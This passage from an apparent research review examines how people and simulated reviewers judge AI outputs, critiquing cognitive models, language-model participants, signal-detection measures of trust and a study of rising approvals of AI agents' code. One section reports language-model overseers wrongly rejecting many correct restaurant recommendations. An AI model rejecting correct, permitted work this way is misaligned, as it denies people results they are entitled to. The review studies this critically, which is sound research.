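In the main study, 335 people recruited online practised on ten cases with feedback and then judged 36 without feedback, 18 of them with the explanation on screen. They did this twice, on tasks about wine, forest types or people's incomes. The team turned away another 165 people who failed the comprehension questions, so the simulated population leaves out the third of recruits who found the screen hardest to understand.

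For each set of 18 test decisions, the team fitted every strategy and kept the one that explained the choices best. About 14% of participants matched random guessing better than any real strategy. The team then drew new simulated people from the fitted parameters. Their average accuracy, in percent, compares with that of the real participants like this:

| Explanation | Income: people / simulated | Forest: people / simulated | Wine: people / simulated |
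|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, on screen | 85.8 / 78.9 | 94.7 / 96.4 | 83.8 / 80.9 |
| Importance, on screen | 80.1 / 77.4 | 61.7 / 64.6 | 65.4 / 65.8 |
| Attribution, in practice only | 79.7 / 73.4 | 56.6 / 56.2 | 66.7 / 68.2 |
| Importance, in practice only | 73.7 / 69.3 | 58.6 / 57.5 | 69.1 / 68.8 |
| None | 68.4 / 60.5 | 58.0 / 55.8 | 61.3 / 64.8 |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between simulated and human accuracy on the income task when they separate the strategies, and 0.99 when they compare the types of explanation. The simulated people use parameters taken from the same 335 participants, so the correlations show that the model can reproduce the data it was fitted to, but not how well it would predict other people.

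A correlation can also stay high when the simulation is wrong in every condition. On the income task, the simulated people did worse than the real ones by 3 to 8 points in all five rows, which hardly lowers the correlation. A designer might not mind, as long as the differences between designs are right. With the explanation on screen, both real and simulated people did better with attribution bars than with importance bars in all three tasks. The simulated advantage was close to the real one for forests (32 points, against 33 in people) and wine (15 against 18), but far too small for incomes (1.5 against 5.7).

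The match is worse for individual strategies. On the wine task, people who had practised with importance bars and then seemed to add them up from memory did not do significantly better than people who had never seen an explanation. But simulated participants using the same strategy were in the top group, along with those who could see attribution bars. Anyone using the model to decide which strategy to teach for the wine task would have recommended this one.

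### Two fit scores that disagree

The team also compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning programs used to simulate people: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. They scored each by likelihood, the probability it assigned to the choices people actually made. CoAX scored highest with every type of explanation. For attribution bars, it assigned people's choices a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for the neural network.

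A model with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit a given set of choices better, so researchers often add a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of parameters) × log(number of decisions)

and lower is better. With 18 decisions, each parameter costs 2.9 points. The average scores were:

| Explanation | CoAX | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
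|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.7 | 26.7 | 27.7 |
| Importance | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| Attribution | 25.7 | 26.7 | 22.3 | 21.3 |

For attribution bars, two of the three baselines score better than CoAX, although the paper bolds CoAX's score as the best. Judging by the printed numbers, CoAX's score there is penalized for about five parameters and each baseline's for two.

More worryingly, the paper doesn't compare CoAX with a model that guesses every decision at random. Such a model has no parameters, and its BIC for 18 two-way decisions is 25.0. CoAX's average BIC is higher (worse) in every row. Participants were plainly better than chance, so they weren't just guessing, but 18 decisions are too few to justify several parameters per person. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the method, because random guessing was one of the candidate strategies. If the team always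 kept the strategy with the lowest BIC, no score should have been above 25.0.

The fitted parameters raise a similar problem for anyone who wants to reuse this population. The search allowed between one and four attributes per person. For people who added up the bars, the paper reports a mean of 3.75 attributes and a standard deviation of 1.07, but numbers between one and four with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.83. The reported spread of the memory limit is also impossible. A designer would need the individual fits to know how much these people differed.

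### Virtual experiments

Having fitted the model, the team used it to run experiments that would be expensive with people. They simulated 100 participants per condition and varied three things, on the wine and forest tasks:

- **Training length**, from 1 to 13 practice cases. Without an explanation on screen, accuracy rose with practice and then levelled off. With attribution bars it was at its highest from the start and stayed there.
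- **Number of attributes**, from one to nine. More attributes lowered accuracy without an explanation. Importance bars softened the drop, and with attribution bars accuracy went up.
- **Explanation method**, meaning which of four algorithms calculated the bars. SHAP and LIME, two popular ones, did about equally well, though LIME helped less with attribution bars. The simplest algorithm, Input Gradients, did worst.

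Bin Rawshan and colleagues rightly present these results as hypotheses for later studies with people, though some deserve more confidence than others. The flat line for attribution bars follows from the model's equations, because a simulated person who can see the bars adds them up without using any memory of earlier cases, and so does not improve with practice. A real beginner, however, may take a few cases to work out what the bars mean.

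The experiment on attributes also goes beyond the data, because all the human participants saw five attributes and nothing in the fit shows how people cope with nine. They may skip some, lose count or give up on the explanation. The comparison of algorithms seems safer, because people would see the same kind of screen and only the lengths of the bars would change.

The team also warns that CoAX leaves out trust and satisfaction, and that designers who optimise explanations for the model alone may neglect both. This matters for approval screens because someone can predict an AI's answer perfectly and still accept too many wrong ones. The team suggests estimating reliance by having the model also simulate the person's own answer to the underlying question, but hasn't tested this on people.

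### Choosing between accuracy and time

CoAX assigns each person a strategy after the fact. A second paper, *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), introduces CoXAM, a model that chooses its own strategy. The study compared two kinds of explanation. Weights are numbers to multiply by each attribute before adding up the results. Rules are a decision tree, with steps such as "if alcohol is above 11, check the acidity next". Participants either predicted the AI's label, as before, or changed one attribute so that the AI would switch to the other label.

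Each strategy produces a measure of how clear the evidence is. For weights, this is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If three attributes contribute 6, −2 and −1, the evidence is 3/9 = 0.33. If they contribute 6, 2 and 1, it is 1. For predictions, a drift diffusion process turns this into a probability of each answer and an expected time. The model then values each strategy as

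value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected seconds

where γ is how much the person minds spending time. If γ were 0.01, for example, a strategy that took two seconds longer would have to be two percentage points more accurate to be worth using. A small neural network, trained beforehand on four other datasets, learns which strategy tends to have the highest value.

This explains why simulated people who saw both kinds of explanation on the wine task mostly followed the rules, although judging by the weights was slightly more accurate. Following the rules took 9.1 seconds, and using the weights took 11.1. But these times are based on assumed values of one second for reading an item and two for a piece of mental arithmetic, and the team didn't try to match people's actual response times.

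The main study had 340 participants and, according to the paper, 27,600 trials. (With 80 trials each, 340 people would make 27,200.) The team had excluded another 300 recruits who failed the comprehension questions, almost half of the total. Three findings stood out:

- Rules were harder to remember than to read. On mushrooms, people were right 79% of the time with the rules on screen and 64% without. With weights, it made no clear difference whether they were on screen.
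- The better explanation depended on the data. With explanations on screen, rules beat weights for mushrooms, 79% to 66%. Without them, people who had learned weights did better on wine, 72% to 64%.
- Changing the AI's answer was much harder than predicting it. On wine, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules.

CoXAM reproduced this general pattern. For predictions, the correlation across 12 conditions was 0.91 and the typical error was 1.8 points. For changing the answer, the correlation fell to 0.72 and the typical error rose to 5.5 points. Again, these matches are on the data used for fitting. The team fitted three parameters to each person's 40 predictions, then used them to simulate predictions. One parameter is the noise in a person's decisions, which largely determines how often they are right, so a close match in average accuracy is not very surprising.

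Predicting individual choices is a harder test of the model. On predictions, CoXAM had a better likelihood than every baseline and a better BIC (lower is better) than all but one. The exception was on mushrooms with rules, where following the decision tree scored 47.1 to CoXAM's 52.5. But most of the baselines were poor. Predicting 40 choices by coin toss gives a BIC of 55.5, and every baseline did worse than that on the wine task. CoXAM beat the coin toss by 1.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the explanation and dataset.

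For the attribute that people chose to change, the paper's BIC scores for CoXAM include no penalty for fitted parameters, since each score is exactly twice the misfit. With a penalty for all three parameters, CoXAM loses four of the six comparisons to a simple rule that picks each attribute in proportion to its overall importance to the AI and has nothing fitted to people. But one of the three parameters affects only how far people move an attribute, not which one they pick. With a penalty for only the other two, CoXAM wins all six comparisons, four of them by less than two points.

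The paper estimates that, with rules, people repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials instead of working out a new one. This is plausible, as some students in the preliminary interviews described doing so, but the percentage comes from the model, and nobody observed the strategies in the main study.

CoAX and CoXAM have so far shown that a model with sensible psychological parts can describe how people use explanations, and that it often ranks the explanations correctly once it has been fitted to the results. Neither study fitted the model to some explanations and then predicted behaviour with another, which is the test designers would most want. Tejeda's team did at least leave out a tenth of the decisions at a time when fitting its model.

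### Language models as participants

A language model needs no fitting, so comparing it with people can't be circular in the way that comparing a fitted model with them can. However, its training data may include descriptions of the experiment.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic psychology and economics experiments in *HumanStudy-Bench* and had ten language models take part. The experiments date from 1946 to 2007 and include studies of framing, anchoring and bargaining. Each simulated study had as many participants as the original, and the team applied the original statistical tests to the answers. They set up participants in four ways: with no description; with an instruction to act as a human participant; with an age, gender and occupation; or with those details and a life story.

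The first score measures whether simulated and human data agree that an effect exists. If π_h is the probability of the effect given the human data and π_a its probability given the simulated data, then

agreement = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

If the human data make an effect 99% probable and the simulated data make it 20% probable, the agreement score is 0.21. Simulated data that always made an effect 50% probable would score 0.5. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details, scored 0.53, and the average across models and set-ups was 0.40. These averages combine high and low scores, because the simulated participants tended to reproduce an effect well or miss it almost completely.

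The second score multiplies the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes by a factor for how closely their overall scales match. A perfect replication with new people would score about 0.93, because the original results include some chance variation. The best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.27. Its effects had roughly the right scale (0.90 out of 1), but the correlation was only 0.29, and no set-up got above 0.31.

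The language models produced effects of about the right size overall, but they were poor at predicting which effects would be largest. This error is especially serious when choosing an agent feature, because a designer with five candidates needs to know which one has the largest effect.

Most of the remedies did little. Adding demographic details improved the first score for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story did not improve it further on average. Changing how random the answers were had no consistent effect, and mixing all ten models to get more variety made the results worse. Liu and colleagues also found no advantage for larger models, but most of the ten they tested were small or low-cost, such as GPT-5 Nano, so this may not hold for the strongest models.

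Memorisation doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, because the models usually identified the experiments and still failed to reproduce them. The team's explanation is that a language model gives a typical participant's likely answer, while real participants' answers vary.

### Stated beliefs and simulated behaviour

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking the language model in advance how different people would behave can reveal such failures. It used the trust game, a standard economic experiment. One player has $10 and decides how much to send to another. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to give back. The amount sent is the usual measure of trust, although in this report's terms it is closer to reliance.

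The team asked three language models how traits such as age, education or openness affect the amount people send. They then had the same models play 50 characters with different traits and compared the predicted order of amounts sent with the order in the game. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

The rank correlation was 1 for openness in every test, but always negative for education, from −0.10 to −0.60. The median across traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the rules of the game before asking didn't help overall. Even when the order was right, the size of the effect could be far off. When the models estimated dollar amounts, the share of variation they attributed to openness differed by about 55 percentage points from the share in their own simulated games.

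Some of these correlations mean little by themselves. US citizenship, for example, has only two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, are also old. Mannekote and colleagues compare language models' simulations with the same models' predictions, not with people, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the simulated players behaved like real ones. The results do suggest that a language model may give a sensible account of how cautious reviewers respond to warnings, yet simulate cautious reviewers who do something else.

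The team also tried to correct the models by telling them which beliefs to act on. This tended to make behaviour less consistent with those beliefs, which suggests that putting human findings into a prompt may not produce matching behaviour.

### Simulated computer users

In *COGENT*, Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model behave more like a person by giving it more structure. Their system simulates someone using a desktop computer. Separate modules, all running on GPT-5.4, determine what the person notices on the screen, what they remember, how they interpret the situation and what they do next. A researcher can edit any of these modules.

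In one demonstration, a simulated user with low carefulness submitted an appointment request immediately, while one with high carefulness reviewed it first. In another, a highly frustrated user asked for help after one failed attempt, while a calmer one tried again. Differences like these are desirable in simulated reviewers, but each demonstration had only one run per setting. The runs show that the program responds to the setting, not that real people differ in this way or by this much.

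The team then tested COGENT against recordings of people at work. COGENT predicted each of 1,208 actions from the recorded events before it, so errors couldn't build up. It got 59.8% exactly right, compared with 53.7% for the same language model with a simple instruction to act like a human user. The team did not use the recordings to fit COGENT's parameters to individuals, so this is a more demanding test than the correlations for CoAX and CoXAM.

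In a second test, COGENT carried out 43 tasks by itself. The team measured how far its sequence of actions was from those of people, where 0 means identical. COGENT scored 0.51 and the simple instruction scored 0.61, but COGENT also uses the language model more often at each step. When the team gave the simple instruction a similar amount of computation, by taking a majority vote among five proposals, it scored 0.53, which is not significantly different from COGENT's score. At least on this measure, much of the gain may come from extra computation and not from the psychological design.

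COGENT was still about twice as far from the average person as people were from one another. A simulated user would need to match people much more closely to pass for another member of the group.

The result most relevant to work on trust comes from Chi and colleagues, who compared COGENT's running values for frustration, effort, time pressure and four other inner states with reports from 42 people. The simulation was good at reproducing which states go together (a rank correlation of 0.86), though not how strongly. It did not reproduce the links between states and behaviour. People under more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the simulated user, if anything, switched more. People who reported more effort also made more decisions for each point they scored, but the simulated user showed no reliable link. These findings rest on a single simulated run. Still, a simulated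 reviewer could have the same fault, with a "trust" value that rises and falls believably but isn't reflected in its approvals.

### Overseers that lean towards rejection

Language models also differ from people in their overall tendency to accept or reject work. The five language-model overseers that Chen and colleagues studied rejected almost every wrong restaurant recommendation, but also many correct ones. The pooled rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 39% to 60% as the assistant described its own checking at greater length.

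Chen's team interprets this as a pure shift in the criterion. In the sign convention used here, c rose from 0.94 to 1.58, while d′ stayed roughly level, going from 2.42 to 2.68. The rise in wrongful rejections is solid, but the claim about d′ depends on very few judgments. The models missed about 4 of 285 errors with no account and none with the longest account. If they had missed four again, d′ would have fallen to about 1.9. When almost every error is caught, signal detection provides little evidence about whether sensitivity has changed.

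Labeling each piece of evidence with the name of the restaurant it described cut the odds of rejecting correct work by about two thirds. Before that, the models' most common stated reason for a wrongful rejection was that it was unclear which restaurant a review referred to. Human overseers might have the same trouble, but Chen's team didn't test any.

Hossain's volunteers can be compared only roughly with these language models because the tasks are very different. The volunteers also became stricter as the approval screen showed more, but their c rose from −0.75 to −0.19, so they still leaned toward acceptance. A designer who used the models as stand-ins for the volunteers would worry about needless refusals, when the volunteers' main problem was approving unsafe requests.

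### Combining equations with language models

A fitted decision model can represent how real people differ, and a researcher can see which parameter is responsible for a result. But the model can't process text, so it can't predict the effect of new wording. The simulated X-ray reviewers have a d′ and a c for one particular disclaimer, and those values don't change if the designer rewrites it. CoAX is a little less limited because it takes the actual bar lengths as input, but somebody still had to interview people and write a strategy for each type of explanation.

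A language model can respond to any disclaimer, log or approval screen that fits in a prompt. It can also take several steps in a realistic task, as COGENT does. But it has no setting for strictness or skill estimated from people, and asking for a "cautious reviewer" doesn't determine how cautious that reviewer will be.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) combines the two, with a method called Equation-to-Behavior Prompting. The prompt gives the language model an equation for changing its beliefs, and the model then plays a judge who hears evidence selected by a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and decides whether to convict. One of the equations is Grether's α–β model, named after an economist who studied how people depart from ideal reasoning:

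new odds of guilt = (old odds)^(weight on prior belief) × (strength of evidence)^(weight on evidence)

With both weights at 1, this is the standard rule for updating probabilities. If a judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and hears evidence that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if innocent, the belief rises to 56%. A judge who gives the same evidence a weight of 2 ends up at 79%.

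The paper tested this model with its two weights set to 1 and 2, alongside three other accounts of how people change their minds. It reports that the strongest language models convicted at a stable level of belief, while smaller ones were less consistent. It also claims the method models human decisions better than describing a character does, because it gives the researcher numerical control.

That control solves only part of the problem. A language model that follows an equation will behave like real judges only if the equation's weights match theirs, so the researcher has to estimate the weights from people's decisions, as with d′ and c. The equation also takes the strength of the evidence as given. In a real case, the judge has to assess that strength from words, and a language model may assess it differently than a person would.

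Bin Rawshan and colleagues prefer to keep the cognitive model as the main simulator and use a language model to support it. They suggest that the language model could add background knowledge to the part of CoXAM that chooses a strategy, or translate a written explanation into attributes and rules that CoXAM can process. A similar design for approval screens would use a language model to read the screen and rate how sound the request looks, then apply a criterion fitted to real reviewers to determine whether to accept it. Researchers could check the two parts separately by comparing the ratings with people's ratings of the same screens, and the acceptances with people's decisions.

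## What a change in decisions says about trust

Fitted decision models describe what people accept and reject, but some researchers also treat the fitted parameters as a measure of trust. Herse and colleagues conclude from the X-ray experiment that an agent can lower trust by adding a disclaimer and raise it by removing one, because people's decisions changed in those directions. But a reviewer may accept more for reasons that have little to do with trust. The agent may have improved, mistakes may do less harm than before, or the reviewer may be rushing to clear a long queue at the end of the day.

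### Why the criterion might measure trust

Lee and See argue in their review *Trust in automation* (2004) that nobody can fully understand a complicated automated system, so people use their attitude towards it to decide whether to rely on it. If this is right, a reviewer who trusts the agent should need less evidence before accepting, which in signal detection means a lower criterion. Sheridan applied signal detection to trust in *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation* (2019), and Herse's team cite him for the link between a person's criterion and their trust.

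The criterion comes from choices people make anyway, so nobody has to interrupt them with a questionnaire after every X-ray. It is also a better measure than the acceptance rate, which rises when the agent improves even if the reviewer doesn't change. For example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.41 accepts 68% of outputs from an agent that is right 60% of the time, and 73% from one that is right 75% of the time.

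The evidence that c tracks trust is thin. Herse and colleagues refer to a "demonstrated linear relationship" between the two, citing their team's earlier paper, *Using trust to determine user decision making & task outcome* (2021). That paper measured trust with a version of the trust game in which participants started with ten points, each of which would spare them one image in a later classification task. They could give points to the agent, which received three times as many and returned anywhere from none to all of its points. Lu notes in *Adapted trust game*, a catalogue entry on the method, that the study's questionnaire only checked whether participants understood the task. So the relation, whatever its size, is between c and the points people gave away. The abstract reports that this measure predicted how well people did on the task, but gives no figure for c.

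For the simulation, the team did use questionnaire trust, and predicted it from c with a regression. They don't report the slope or how well the line fitted, so readers can't tell how strong the relation is. It would probably look weak even if the true relation were fairly strong, because each estimate of c comes from only about ten decisions. If the true criteria had a standard deviation of 0.5 across people and a correlation with trust of strength 0.5 (both numbers are invented), a standard error of 0.43 in each c would reduce the strength of the observed correlation to about 0.38. The criterion would then explain about 14% of the variation in trust scores, which is too little to sort people reliably into low, moderate and high trust.

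A more basic problem with the regression is that it uses a questionnaire participants filled in once, after some practice with the agent but before the main task. At best, it can show that people who trusted the agent more at the start had lower criteria than other people, but a claim about disclaimers requires evidence that a person's criterion changes when their trust changes. Participants filled in a second questionnaire at the end, but by then everyone had seen all three versions of the agent, so it can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer either.

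Herse and colleagues might reply that the questionnaire measures the wrong kind of trust. They distinguish a stable, long-term attitude from "dynamic" trust, which changes with the situation, and they use c to measure the dynamic kind. The distinction is reasonable, but if decisions are the only measure of dynamic trust, saying that a disclaimer lowered it only means that people accepted less often.

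### The best cut-off depends on reliability and costs

Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible. They should accept an output if

chance it is correct × cost of a wrong rejection > chance it is incorrect × cost of a wrong acceptance

These chances depend on how often the agent is right overall and on the reviewer's impression of the output, x. With the two bell curves centred on d′/2 and −d′/2, an impression of x is exp(d′x) times as likely to come from a correct output as from an incorrect one. So the reviewer should accept if

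share correct × exp(d′x) × cost of a wrong rejection > share incorrect × cost of a wrong acceptance

Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

c* = ln[(share incorrect × cost of a wrong acceptance) / (share correct × cost of a wrong rejection)] / d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1, this gives:

| Agent is right | A wrong acceptance costs | Best criterion c* | Correct outputs accepted | Incorrect outputs accepted |
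|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | the same as a wrong rejection | −0.41 | 82% | 46% |
| 95% of the time | the same as a wrong rejection | −2.94 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 95% of the time | ten times as much | −0.64 | 87% | 56% |

In the second row, the ideal reviewer accepts almost everything, including 99% of the incorrect outputs. This is the right policy for someone whose judgement is much less reliable than the agent's, even though it resembles blind trust. Most of the outputs that look wrong to this reviewer are correct. So if an agent's accuracy improves from 60% to 95%, a reviewer who starts accepting far more of its outputs may be adjusting correctly.

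In the third row the agent is exactly as reliable as in the second, but the criterion is back near its value for the much worse agent. The reviewer has only taken account of the consequences of a mistake, so reading c as trust would wrongly suggest that trust had collapsed. The participants in the X-ray experiment faced no penalty for errors and never learned how accurate the agent was. Differences in their criteria could therefore come from different guesses about its accuracy, or from how much they minded being wrong about pneumonia.

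The best criterion also depends on d′, so a reviewer who gets better at spotting errors should also move the cut-off. If an agent is right 60% of the time, and wrongly accepting its work is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the best criterion is −0.41 for a d′ of 1 and −0.20 for a d′ of 2. Herse and colleagues chose c partly because changes in d′ don't affect it, but that is true only of the formula, which measures the cut-off separately from skill.

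The approval screens tested by Hossain's team show how much this could matter. From the plain prompt to the rearranged screen, d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77 and c rose from −0.75 to −0.19. A reviewer who saw the odds and the costs in exactly the same way on both screens would have gone from −0.75 to −0.53, simply because the evidence was clearer. That is about two fifths of the whole change. (The study couldn't rule out that d′ stayed the same, so this share is very uncertain.)

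Running the formula backwards gives the belief about the agent's accuracy that would make a reviewer's criterion the best one. The reviewer in the earlier example became stricter when the agent added a disclaimer. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, this reviewer acted as if the agent were right 69% of the time before the disclaimer and 58% of the time after it. The change could reflect a loss of trust, but the reviewer would make the same choices if they still thought the agent was right 69% of the time and the disclaimer had made a wrong acceptance seem 60% worse than a wrong rejection. No amount of accept-or-reject data from this reviewer can separate the two explanations.

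*A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) describes an older experiment that illustrates how strongly potential losses can drive behaviour. Sixty students steered a simulated drill, which earned them three minerals a second. An alarm told them when a cart in a hidden window was ready. Switching windows and responding to a cart earned them another 100 minerals if it was ready and lost them 50 if it wasn't. Each student had one of four alarms, which were about equally good at telling ready carts from unready ones. The most cautious alarm caught 67% of ready carts with 3% false alarms, and the least cautious caught 91% with 15%.

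The students went to look after about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between the four versions. Zuniga and colleagues attribute this to how little the students gave up by following the alarm. A two-second look would have meant giving up six minerals, so even an alarm that was right one time in ten would have been worth following. They also built a computer model that learned only from its rewards, with no explicit memory of the alarm's record. Its responses to the alarms closely matched the students', although there were only four group averages to compare. The students may well have trusted some of the alarms more than others, but they didn't rate their trust, and their behaviour would not have shown the difference.

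### Rising approvals in code review

The same difficulty arises outside the laboratory. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents. The agents had submitted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, to public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each person had judged at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The team split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

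The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of reviews to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The paper also reports a larger rise, from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the last. That rise is less certain, because the paper doesn't make clear whether every reviewer contributes equally to each tenth. If the tenths are based on how many reviews a reviewer had already done, the last one comes mostly from the busiest reviewers, who may have been more lenient all along.

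Most reviews end with comments and no verdict, so a review without an approval is usually not a rejection. Among reviews with a verdict, approvals made up 71% in the first tenth and 88% in the last.

Meanwhile, reviewers' comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. The typical time from when a request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

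Yu and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Calibration: reviewers have seen the agents do good work, and reasonably need less convincing.
- Workload: reviewers have a growing backlog, so requests wait longer, and reviewers end up approving them.
- Habituation: after many harmless requests, reviewers approve by reflex and no longer look closely.

They favour habituation, possibly made worse by workload. They argue mainly that well-calibrated reviewers would approve more but inspect as carefully as before, whereas these reviewers commented less. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments, with a correlation of −0.56.

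This argument has two weaknesses. First, reviewers write comments largely to ask for changes, so someone who approves more will write fewer comments even if they read every line. If approved requests never received comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the rise in approvals from the first tenth to the last would by itself lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, nearly all of the observed fall. Real reviewers sometimes comment on code they approve, so the rise in approvals probably explains less of the fall than that. Comparing comments only among approved requests would help, but the paper doesn't report this.

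The other weakness is that it can be reasonable to check an agent with a good record less, because checking takes time. An editor reads the hundredth article from a reliable writer less suspiciously than the first. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduction in checking may be rational, but think reviewers cut back more than is rational. To show this, they would need to know how good the code was.

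The waiting times don't settle much either. They include time in the queue, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading. Changes in waiting time were almost unrelated to changes in approval, which counts a little against the workload explanation, but a long wait can also mean that the reviewer was on holiday rather than busy.

The study makes it unlikely that reviewers became less strict in general. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of code written by people in the same projects. In January, reviewers approved human code more often than agent code, 37.8% to 30.7%. By June, they approved agent code about 10 points more often. So something changed about the agents' code or how reviewers treated it.

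The authors can't rule out that the code got better, since all four main agents received updates that year. They offer some evidence against this. The typical request didn't get smaller, and in regressions for each reviewer, approval was related to how many agent requests the person had reviewed but hardly at all to the date. But a request can stay the same size and have fewer bugs. And each reviewer's experience increases with the date, so a regression can't separate the two well when a typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews.

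The study's biggest gap is that nobody knew which requests contained faulty code. Without that information, decisions can't be classified as hits or false alarms, so the study can't estimate d′ or c. It provides good evidence that experienced reviewers approve more agent code and write less about it, but it doesn't establish whether they trust the agents more or whether they should.

### What to measure besides acceptance

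A designer who only wants to know how many requests reviewers will approve doesn't need the word "trust", because a simulated reviewer makes the same decisions whatever c means. But supporting a claim that a feature raised or lowered trust requires at least four other measures.

The first is a trust questionnaire, given separately for each feature. Guo and Yang's participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. Herse and colleagues say that people can't do this at every step of a collaboration, which is true of ordinary work. A study can also show each feature in its own block of decisions and ask about trust once at the end of the block. If people accept less often with a disclaimer but their trust ratings stay the same, the disclaimer has probably changed something other than trust.

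Researchers should also ask people how accurate they think the agent is, for example how many of its next 20 recommendations will be right. Comparing the answers with the agent's record shows whether people trust it too much or too little. The answers also help to explain a change in the criterion. Suppose the reviewer with the disclaimer puts the agent's accuracy at 85% both before and after. By the formula for c*, they went from treating a wrong acceptance as 2.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection to treating it as 4.1 times as bad. The disclaimer would then have made them more worried about mistakes, and left their opinion of the agent alone. (This assumes that people choose the best cut-off for their beliefs, which they may not do.)

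The comments and waiting times in the code-review study show that checking effort is hard to measure. Better measures are which files and details a reviewer opens and how long the request is on the screen. Effort should be compared between reviews with the same verdict, so that a rise in approvals isn't mistaken for a fall in effort.

Finally, the study needs some outputs that the researchers know to be wrong, so that they can estimate d′ as well as c. A drop in d′ can reveal that a reviewer has stopped reading some outputs. For example, two reviewers might both start with a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.41, working with an agent that is right 60% of the time. One comes to need less convincing, and their criterion falls to −1. The other starts approving half of all outputs unread and judges the rest as before. Both now accept 84% of outputs, and their estimated criteria are nearly the same (−1.00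 and −0.97), but the first reviewer's d′ is still 1 while the second's has dropped to 0.72. Researchers would have to look for a difference of that size in group averages.

Planting wrong outputs in a study makes the agent less reliable. If half the outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is 0, far stricter than the best criterion for an agent that is right 95% of the time. Participants who notice how often the agent fails may therefore become much stricter than they would be at work.

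## Which effects carry over to a new agent design

A designer who only wants to predict decisions doesn't need to model trust, but the predictions still have to hold for an untested design. Suppose a company has measured how a disclaimer changes reviewers' decisions and wants to know what effect it will have with a better version of the agent, next to a new explanation, or a year from now. A simulation can estimate each effect, but the estimates depend on assumptions that fitting the model doesn't test.

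### Three premises

The argument behind such a prediction has three premises:

1. The fitted parameters describe the reviewer, and not just how the reviewer behaved in one study.
2. An agent feature works by moving these parameters, and the study shows how far.
3. Both statements stay true when the design changes.

If all three hold, simulated reviewers with the moved parameters will decide roughly as real ones would.

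One reviewer discussed earlier had a criterion that rose from −0.77 to −0.29 when the agent added a disclaimer, while sensitivity stayed at about 1. Under the first premise, −0.77 is characteristic of this person, so it should be about the same next week. Under the second, the disclaimer adds 0.48 to the criterion. Under the third, it would add the same 0.48 if the agent were right 90% of the time instead of half the time. The reviewer's 80 decisions are some evidence for the second premise but none for the third, because they all concern the same agent.

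### Lucas and the tax credit

Economists argued about the third premise fifty years ago. Government advisers were using large statistical models of the economy, fitted to past data, to simulate policies. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these simulations could "in principle, provide no useful information" about what a different policy would do.

The models calculate the next state of the economy from its present state, the policy, some fitted parameters and chance. To simulate a new policy, economists change the policy and keep the parameters fixed. But the parameters summarise the decisions of firms and households, and those decisions depend on what people expect the policy to be.

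Lucas's clearest example is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Two economists, Hall and Jorgenson, had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms expect any credit to be permanent. A permanent credit makes machines cheaper this year and every other year, so there is no reason to hurry. If the credit will probably be gone next year, there is a very good reason to buy now. In Lucas's equations, switching the credit on raises the amount of machinery firms want in proportion to

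1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

r is the yearly cost of capital (14%), and δ is the rate at which machines wear out (15% a year). p is the chance that a credit in force this year is still there next year, and q is the chance that a missing credit comes back. For a permanent credit, p is 1 and q is almost 0, which gives an effect of 0.29. For a credit that lasts a year and then stays away for five years on average, p is 0 and q is 0.2, which gives an effect of 1.31, 4.5 times as large for the same credit and the same firms. If the credit comes and goes every other year, the effect is about seven times that of the permanent credit.

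Lucas also explains why a good forecasting record isn't evidence that a model can predict the effects of a policy outside past experience. Forecasters at the time kept adjusting their equations to recent errors, which improved their forecasts for the next few months, so a model could forecast well while its parameters drifted. Tejeda's team tested their reliance model on left-out decisions, and success on that test likewise isn't evidence that the model would hold for a new agent design.

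Lucas's argument about decision rules applies to a reviewer's criterion, because the best criterion depends on how reliable the agent is and how harmful mistakes are. If the agent changes, the criterion should change too. However, the argument is strongest for changes that people know about in advance. A reviewer who hasn't noticed that the agent got better may well keep using the same criterion.

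### Parameters that change meaning

Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, raise a problem for the first premise. They had 291 people aged 8 to 30 do three learning tasks in one session, and fitted a reinforcement learning model to each. In such a model, a person's estimate of how good an option is moves towards each new outcome:

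new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

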